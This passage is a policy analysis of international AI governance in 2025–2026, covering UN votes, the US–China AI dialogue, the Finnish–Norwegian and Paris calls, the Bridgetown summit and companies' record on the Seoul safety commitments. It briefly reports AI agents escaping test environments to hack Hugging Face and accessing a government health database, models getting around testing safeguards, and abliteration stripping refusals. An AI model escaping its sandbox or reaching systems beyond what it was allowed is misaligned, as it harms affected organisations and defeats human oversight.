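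The United States objected that the draft favoured certain technologies and approaches. The objection was probably about open-source AI, since critics had also told Russia that it gave open-source technology too much attention.

Chumakov explained the opposition differently, saying Western countries did not want to commit to helping developing countries or to express concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. In *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he accused them of using pretexts to delay decisions. His explanation may be partly true of the United States, but it fits the EU badly because all 27 of its members had signed the Paris statement, which warned about market concentration.

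The draft also failed to unite developing countries. The G77 has more than 130 members, so over 50 of them did not support the text, even if every vote in favour came from the bloc. Zambia, which had helped lead the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies.

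| General Assembly decision | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the Panel and Dialogue, August 2025 | No vote taken | | | |
| Appointing the Panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 72 |
| Russian draft in committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | 10 |

The three decisions in the table were about different things, so they don't necessarily show that support for the UN's work on AI collapsed within 15 months. A government could want a strong, independent Panel and vote against Russia's draft for that reason. Votes had also become routine in the committee, which decided 12 of its 13 texts that day by recorded vote. Even so, drafts on trade and on sand and dust storms each had only three votes against. The 57 votes against the Russian draft show an unusually deep split over who should steer the UN's work on AI, even among governments that want the UN to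 do it.

Russia supports a UN role in governing civilian AI but voted against the resolution on military AI, where UN rules might restrict its armed forces.

The committee's approval is not final. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December 2026, and no vote had been reported by early that month. The Assembly usually confirms what the committee has approved, because the same states sit in both.

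### American policy since September 2026

In a speech to the General Assembly in September 2026, Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme". He called the technology "super intelligence", his preferred name for it. He said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," but added that his government would watch it closely, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

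The next day France chaired the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Kratsios warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the United States and China as taking opposite positions at the meeting.

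Two days later, the two governments announced an agreement on AI during Xi's state visit to Washington. They set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". The White House expected the next exchange by November, as Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) also reported, and the Chinese government expected it in November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

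The Trump administration now accepts that some AI risks need a standing arrangement with its main rival, which is a real change. But its position on global governance has not changed, and in November the United States again voted against a UN text on AI. Two governments can run a channel without a UN mandate or a vote, and the announced terms commit them to talk, not to limit any model.

A channel for incidents could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If such agents broke into a Chinese ministry, officials might mistake it for an American attack, and a quick explanation could stop them from retaliating. Other countries face the same problem without such a channel. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an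 OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

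## The case for common controls on frontier models, as urged in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, incidents like these and warnings from people inside the AI companies convinced a group of governments that declarations were no longer enough. They wanted shared rules for frontier AI, such as compulsory testing before release and an international body that could check compliance. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

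This is a good argument for urgency, but the main difficulty is that while a government can intervene in an arms company on its own territory, none of the leading AI developers is based in Norway or in most of the other countries that want controls.

### Earlier proposals for inspections and red lines

Supporters of strict controls often take the oversight of nuclear energy as their model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most advanced AI would eventually need a similar authority, and Guterres said he would favour one.

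Belfield's 2024 paper describes how such a system could enforce its rules. Each country would regulate frontier developers under its own law, for example by requiring approval before large training runs. An International AI Agency would certify the national regimes, and countries without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. Inspectors could then concentrate on chips and data centres, which are harder to hide or copy than models. But the system would need American cooperation, because American companies design most of these chips.

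The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 by a group of scientists and public figures, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It warned that AI could soon far surpass human abilities, worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics and mass manipulation, and become harder for people to control. More than 200 people signed at the launch, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

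A red line forbids something outright, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. It is stricter than most companies' risk thresholds, because a company that reaches a threshold usually adds safeguards and carries on. By early December 2026, the deadline was weeks away and governments had not agreed on any common red lines for frontier AI.

### The Finnish–Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, issued a joint appeal with other leaders. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, they wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They made three requests:

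- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

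The most ambitious part is the proposed institution, which would convene governments when a model reached certain capabilities, whereas the existing summits follow a calendar. Governments would have to choose the capability thresholds in advance, and someone would need enough access to the models to measure them. The signatories left both matters open and asked states only to "explore" the idea. Asking companies for "mandatory" testing is also odd, because only governments can make it mandatory.

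At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had joined, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

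The first signatories were mostly countries that use frontier AI but do not build it. The United States and China were not among them. France was also missing, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted. None of the four countries that had hosted the AI summit series signed at the launch, and neither did Switzerland, the next host, but the United Arab Emirates, due to host in 2028, did.

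### Macron's Paris Call

Seven weeks later France organised its own appeal. On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was separate from the AI summit series, but its signatories cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul as part of the groundwork.

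The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits governments, researchers and developers to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, so that people can compare them, and to create a public repository of testing tools and results.

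They also committed to share information about incidents and to set up early warnings. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and recognised that their laws need to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers accepted more specific duties:

| Subject | What developers agreed to | Limits of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | No deadline or required level of detail |
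| Outside evaluation | Support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices |
| Shutdown | Build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Covers only operations within the developer's control |
| Removal of safeguards | Acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it | No specific action |
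| Internal governance | Work on clear responsibilities and independent oversight | No deadline |

The shutdown promise is the most useful of these because it covers models that a company has not released. But it does little about open-weight models, which other people run on their own computers. Users can also apply a technique called abliteration to remove a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and developers promised no particular measure against it.

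The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so the effect of this commitment depends on those authorities. If the American government sets no strict standards for frontier models, OpenAI and Anthropic have little to comply with at home.

The Paris Call contains no limit that would stop a company from training or releasing a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted the lack of shared risk limits and reported that CeSIA, a French safety group that had helped organise the red lines call, said the text lacked teeth. The criticism is fair, since the signatories set no deadlines for their promises and no penalties for breaking them.

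The word "verification" seems to have been added late. It is missing from the signatories' list of urgent priorities in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), but appears in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Six states signed the Paris Call on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the Finnish–Norwegian call. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day. By 20 November, 17 states and ten AI developers backed the Paris Call, and three days later Macron counted 18 leaders of countries and 11 AI leaders.

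The companies on the first list were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Several do not build frontier AI, such as Synthesia, which makes software for generating videos. Of the ten companies at the Bletchley testing session, only Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the list. Google and Meta did not sign, and no Chinese company was on the list. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed.

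### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at that year's high-level week of the General Assembly, up from three in 2017. He presented the summit as a way to build on this attention and on the two calls.

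Global Issues reported three days beforehand that the organisers expected about 150 participants, some of them online. They included ministers from Finland and Norway, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN Scientific Panel. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers also expected Chinese experts. Military AI was not on the agenda.

Guterres proposed a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework that would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for every country to put these into practice. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. Guterres also wanted governments to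 use the same terms and learn from each other's serious incidents while keeping their own national approaches, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The organisers had hoped for pledges, but the main results were appeals and proposals:

- The Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.
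- Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropists set up shared regional pools of AI chips, to give every country a basic level of computing power.
- They called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, especially in the Global South.
- Mottley said they had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

Neither Xinhua nor allAfrica mentions a sum of money or a donor for any of these. Most of the list is about access and capacity, although the summit was about safety. Poorer countries have good reason to link them to safety. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government without such a team would struggle to act on a warning about a rogue AI agent.

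### How a framework differs from a treaty

Gill described Guterres's proposal as a framework that countries could use to build their own national systems for AI safety, and stressed that it was neither a treaty nor regulation.

A treaty creates legal duties and can give inspectors a right of entry. It also takes years. The General Assembly, for example, adopted the cybercrime convention five years after deciding to draft it. A framework is a common set of methods and standards that each government may put into its own law. Governments can agree on one faster because they give up less, but, like a summit declaration, it does not bind them.

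Some non-binding frameworks have force. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is not based on a treaty. But it publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks become warier of doing business there. This works largely because the biggest financial powers, including the United States, support it. An AI framework would need a similar consequence for those who ignore it, and Guterres has not yet proposed one.

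| Proposal | Limit on frontier models | Who would check | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines call, September 2025 | Enforceable prohibitions | Left to governments | More than 200 individuals at launch |
| Finnish–Norwegian call, September 2026 | Thresholds that trigger meetings, not yet chosen | Independent evaluators and possibly a new institution | 32 states and the European Commission |
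| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | National authorities and independent evaluators | 18 leaders of countries and 11 AI leaders |
| Guterres's framework, November 2026 | Not yet specified | Independent oversight, with no body named | Not yet put to states for adoption |

The voluntary framework in Guterres's proposal is also in tension with its independent oversight, because it would give overseers no right of access to unreleased models. They would depend on national laws or, as at Bletchley, on the companies' consent.

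The one-year deadline is also ambitious. States took 11 months to agree on the terms of the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which place no restrictions on models. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

### What controls could do without the United States and China

The American government opposes global governance of AI, and China has not signed the Paris Call. Supporters of controls therefore need ways to influence developers whose governments do not take part. They have suggested using access to markets, shared testing and agreements signed by the companies themselves.

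In his message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that agreeing to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition for market access. This could put pressure on companies, since most users of the leading American platforms live outside the United States. The EU already applies its AI Act to foreign companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a similar argument that countries such as Singapore and Malaysia could pool their resources and use their markets to shape AI safety.

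The threat to exclude a company's models is only credible if many countries make it together. A company could leave Barbados with little loss, but would find it much harder to leave the EU, Japan and Canada at once. Excluding the best models would also hurt the countries that did it, so each would be tempted to leave it to others. The American government might also retaliate, since it has already complained about European rules for American technology companies.

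Market rules mainly cover products that a company wants to sell. A ban on sales would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's test environments. A country could make access to its market depend on how a company trains and tests its models, but it would need evidence about work done abroad.

Mottley's proposal has the same problem. She agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said. Such a switch could protect public services that relied on a faulty model, but it would not stop an agent running in a foreign data centre. Compensation would be more useful in that case, if a court could identify the developer and enforce its judgment abroad.

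The signatories have another way to apply pressure, which neither call mentions. The Netherlands, which signed both, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. In principle, the Dutch government could restrict sales of these machines to countries that refuse to regulate frontier AI. That would be close to what Belfield proposed, but it would hurt a major Dutch company and start a serious dispute with the United States.

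**Shared testing.** Governments can test any public model without permission from Washington or Beijing. They can use it like any other customer or, if its weights are open, run it on their own machines. Chinese companies publish many open-weight models, so testers can examine some of China's best models without China's help.

Countries can also look for faults that the developer has missed. In November the UN Scientific Panel published a brief on the value of testing models in local languages, which matters because many models work worse and can be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles. If governments used common testing methods, a result from Nairobi would be useful in Bridgetown, and small countries could share the cost.

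But this kind of testing comes after release, which may be too late. The most severe risks call for tests on unreleased models and information about how the company trained them, which developers promised in the Paris Call only "where appropriate". Testing also doesn't restrict a model unless a government is willing to act on a bad result, so it works best together with conditions on market access.

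Britain hopes to bring more of the important countries into such work. On 12 November it agreed to cooperate more closely with Norway on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also plans to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so it is a better place to seek their agreement than a meeting of countries that already want controls. But the G20 usually works by consensus, so either country could block a demanding text.

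OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could sign the Paris Call without waiting for the American government. Company signatures are the quickest way to proceed when a government refuses to take part, and they can cover the training and internal use of models, which are hard to regulate through market rules. A signature also gives employees and journalists a public standard for judging the company.

However, a company that signs may fear losing ground to rivals that do not, such as Google and Meta. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that leading figures at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Trump has also offered executives a less demanding arrangement, bringing several of them together in September to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

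Signatures are therefore most useful as a first step towards rules that also cover companies that refuse to sign. Until such rules exist, much depends on whether companies keep their voluntary promises, and enough time has passed to check the ones they made in Seoul in 2024.

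## Whether companies kept the promises made in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best test of whether voluntary promises change what AI companies do. Supporters value such promises because they can be made quickly, and Velasco and colleagues add that regular summits hold companies to account, because companies are expected to fulfil a promise made at one summit by the next. Sceptics expect companies to keep a promise only while it requires little of them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), when there is no common legal minimum, a few motivated companies adopt stronger controls while others neglect basic safeguards.

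When the companies signed the Seoul commitments, sceptics could already point to the testing agreed at Bletchley. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four leading developers had not yet given the British institute access to their models before release. It was hard to say whether they had broken a promise, because the Bletchley text is less specific than the Seoul one and had not clearly obliged them to give that access.

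### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials last added names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

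The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight commitments. Commitments I to V are about managing risk, VI is about accountability, and VII and VIII are about transparency. The companies promised to:

- **I.** assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- **II.** set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they chose them and give specific examples
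- **III.** explain which safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds
- **IV.** set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy it at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below that level
- **V.** keep investing in their ability to do all of this
- **VI.** assign the responsibilities and resources needed to keep commitments I to V
- **VII.** tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit
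- **VIII.** explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in assessing their models and their safety framework

The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. This is the easiest promise to check because it has a deadline and requires a public document.

Commitment IV is the most demanding, and it has no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead anyway. But each company sets its own thresholds. The text allows these thresholds to reflect the context in which a model is deployed and "other relevant risk factors". A company could argue that its rivals' behaviour is one of those factors.

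The signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they tell the public and explain why. Neither the governments nor the companies appointed anyone to check compliance, and the text contains no penalties. Researchers and campaign groups have done the checking instead.

### Who published a framework

METR, a research group that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that shows which of the 20 signatories have published a framework.

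| Record | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published after Seoul, by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
| Draft by March 2025, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

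Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework, though xAI's final version was about six months late. IBM only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices such as phones.

At least two of the six holdout signatories still had no published framework 16 months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, names Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

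Mistral objected to the index in a statement to Axios, saying that the reviewers' approach penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That may justify different safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral's framework is missing. The Seoul text has no exemption for open models, and Meta published a framework even though it had released the weights of many of its models.

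Cohere and Naver are not among the leading developers, but both published frameworks. That weakens an argument another company outside that group could also make, that it has nothing to report because the commitments apply only to frontier models.

Publishing a document was only part of the promise. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, announced that most signatories had failed to live up to every component of the promise. It named Meta, Mistral and xAI. Meta had published a framework by then, so the group's complaint about Meta must have concerned the framework's content.

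### What reviewers found in the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) carried out the most detailed review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher proposed each score, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

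The Future of Life Institute used a broader and less mechanical method. It collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts used that evidence to give each company letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks. The experts could weigh the indicators within each area as they saw fit.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Grade for safety frameworks, Future of Life Institute |
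|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | No framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F |

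A company could score badly on Stelling and colleagues' deliberately ambitious benchmark without breaking a Seoul promise. For example, most companies lost points for having no executive in charge of risk, though no company had promised one in Seoul. However, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%, so most companies could do much better without inventing new practices.

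Neither group of reviewers is neutral. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against extreme risks, as Axios pointed out, and several of its graders share its concerns. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which then came third, though Stelling and colleagues disclose that help. The two reviews still agree on the top two companies and on several weaknesses directly relevant to the Seoul text.

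The signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without defining them. Commitment II requires companies to explain how they chose their thresholds, but even Anthropic had not done so, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold for biological and similar weapons. It shared its list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations.

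**Safeguards.** The companies were much more precise about how they would prevent model theft than misuse, probably because they could borrow established cybersecurity methods. They were weakest on loss of control, where the median score was 6%. Most described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had. This accurately reflects the state of the science, but it means they could not yet fulfil commitment III for one of the most serious risks.

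**Conditions for stopping.** Nine of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, one of the better results. But most left themselves discretion over whether to pause, so outsiders can't learn what would make them stop a dangerous model. They also left the final decision to senior executives. At OpenAI, for example, the leadership can overrule the company's safety advisory group.

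### The study of the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined a different set of promises, which the Biden administration obtained from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

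The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret.

The study has no indicators for risk thresholds or for stopping development, so its scores cannot show whether companies kept commitments II and IV from Seoul. But the Seoul signatories also affirmed eight "current best practices", which match the eight White House commitments almost exactly. They include red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), protecting weights and reporting a model's limitations. Ten of the 16 companies in the study also signed the Seoul text, and five of those ten (Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta and Nvidia) scored zero on protecting weights.

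Wang and colleagues blame part of the poor record on the design of the White House commitments, which were vaguely worded and required no reporting on what each company did. The Seoul text improved on them by requiring a public document by a fixed date, but it also requires no reporting on what each company does afterward, so a company can publish a framework and then ignore it.

### Google's record on the eight commitments

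Google is a useful company to check against the whole list because it had a framework before Seoul, can afford to keep its promises, and has since rewritten the framework. The table draws on the two reviews of frameworks and covers the period up to June 2026.

| Commitment | What Google did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Tests for weapons, cyber, manipulation and AI research risks, with some outside testing | Largely kept |
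| II. Set and explain thresholds | Has thresholds, but made several less precise in version 3.0 | Partly kept |
| III. Explain safeguards | Links security levels to capabilities, but is still researching safeguards against loss of control | Partly kept |
| IV. Stop if risks stay too high | Removed most of the force of its earlier pause commitments | Weakened |
| V. Keep improving | Added manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework | Largely kept |
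| VI. Assign responsibility | Replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" | Weakened |
| VII. Inform the public | Publishes its framework and reports on its models, but does not promise to publish test results | Partly kept |
| VIII. Explain outsiders' role | Uses outside testers, but has no outside audit of its framework | Partly kept |

Version 2.0 of Google's framework, for instance, set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. In version 3.0, Google replaced that period with "historical rates". An outsider could have tried to test a model against the old threshold but would struggle to do so with the new one.

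Google also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. It could therefore release a dangerous model on the grounds that a similar one is already available. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, though the signatories had promised to give reasons. The weaker rule makes it easier for Google to defend releasing a model it should have held back, though it does not prove that Google has done so.

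The best-known dispute over Google's record concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released an experimental version in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google published one about three weeks later. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them.

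The text supports neither side completely. Google had promised to assess risks before deployment and to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations, but the text sets no deadline for the report, so Google could be late without clearly breaking its promise. Still, people who want to know whether a model is safe need the information when they start using it, and three weeks is a long time to wait when the model is already public.

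### Frameworks that companies loosened or tightened

xAI's record is worse. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of cyber capabilities, according to Stelling and colleagues. It released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. In August, xAI published the final framework without the thresholds. It also replaced the draft's firm commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them unredacted documents.

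The clearest evidence for the sceptics is that xAI set a limit in a draft framework, built a model that exceeded it and then removed the limit. The draft was not yet binding even on xAI's own terms, but the company was by then five months past the deadline for a finished framework.

Anthropic changed its framework more openly. In February 2026 it removed its promise to pause unilaterally and explained its reasons at length, as Stelling and colleagues note in an update to their paper. It kept the promise to explain changes but withdrew much of the promise to stop. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

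The reviewers criticised the other leading companies for similar changes. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, while Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their commitments to pause.

The companies have a serious argument for these changes. If a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the public may be no safer, and the careful company loses money and influence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. But if each company judges its own risk relative to the others', any company that lowers its standards gives the rest a reason to do the same. Competition was already fierce in May 2024, when the companies signed commitment IV, which makes no exception for it.

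By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would do so only if several well-resourced companies, including ones in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. In Seoul, each company had promised to stop on its own if it could not make a model safe enough.

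Some changes strengthened the commitments. Anthropic added commitments to outside audits. In the second version of its framework, Meta promised to publish how it intends each frontier model to behave, and then the results of tests of whether the model does so. Google now considers more kinds of risk, as the table shows. On the whole, the leading companies have committed to look for more dangers and to tell outsiders more about them, but have left themselves more freedom to go ahead despite those dangers.

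### How much of this Seoul caused

Ritchie and colleagues write that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. These three companies therefore influenced the commitments more than the commitments influenced them.

The summits may still have had some effect on the early frameworks. Google DeepMind published its first version days before the Seoul summit. British officials had also encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before Bletchley, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, and OpenAI's framework appeared the month after Bletchley. Neither company has shown that a summit changed its plans.

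The evidence is stronger for the nine companies that published after signing. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all did so in the first ten days of February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit or as it opened, so the deadline probably affected at least when they published.

It is less clear whether these companies would have eventually written frameworks without the summit. The EU had already passed its AI Act, and its rules for general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025. A company that expected to need a framework for European regulators might have brought it forward to please the summit's hosts. This explanation is less convincing for Meta, which later declined to sign the EU's code of practice.

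Among Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI signed in Seoul or later, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. None of the five had published a framework by the end of 2025. The Future of Life Institute gave both Zhipu AI and Alibaba a D- on safety frameworks. Signing therefore made little visible difference in China, where companies look mainly to their own government for rules. Five companies are too few to prove much, but the comparison suggests that the Seoul deadline worked best on companies that already faced pressure from customers, employees or Western regulators.

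There is some evidence that frameworks affect what companies do with their models. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Commitments I to IV describe this kind of decision. Anthropic was one of these companies, and its decision is good evidence that a voluntary framework can change a company's conduct. It is poor evidence that the Seoul summit did so, because Anthropic acted under a policy it had first published in 2023, before the summit.

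### From voluntary promises to law

The Seoul summit may have had its most lasting effect through legislation. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe. A company can show it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, the law's term for the most severe large-scale dangers, must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Velasco and colleagues say the Code built on the commitments made at the summits.

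Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but Meta, which did not sign it, must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. If Mistral has a model that falls under these rules, it may now have to give regulators the kind of document it never published after Seoul, though the public would not necessarily see it.

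California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The promise made in Seoul to publish a framework has thus become a legal duty in California, and a company's promises about its own conduct have become partly enforceable.

The new laws also go further on accidents than the Seoul text, in which companies agreed only to "work toward information sharing". SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. In both states the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Signatories of the EU Code have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on severity.

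However, fining companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write weaker ones. California can try to enforce a promise to stop training a dangerous model, but a company that promises only to "consider" stopping has little to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. A fine of $1 million is also small for companies that spend billions on data centres.

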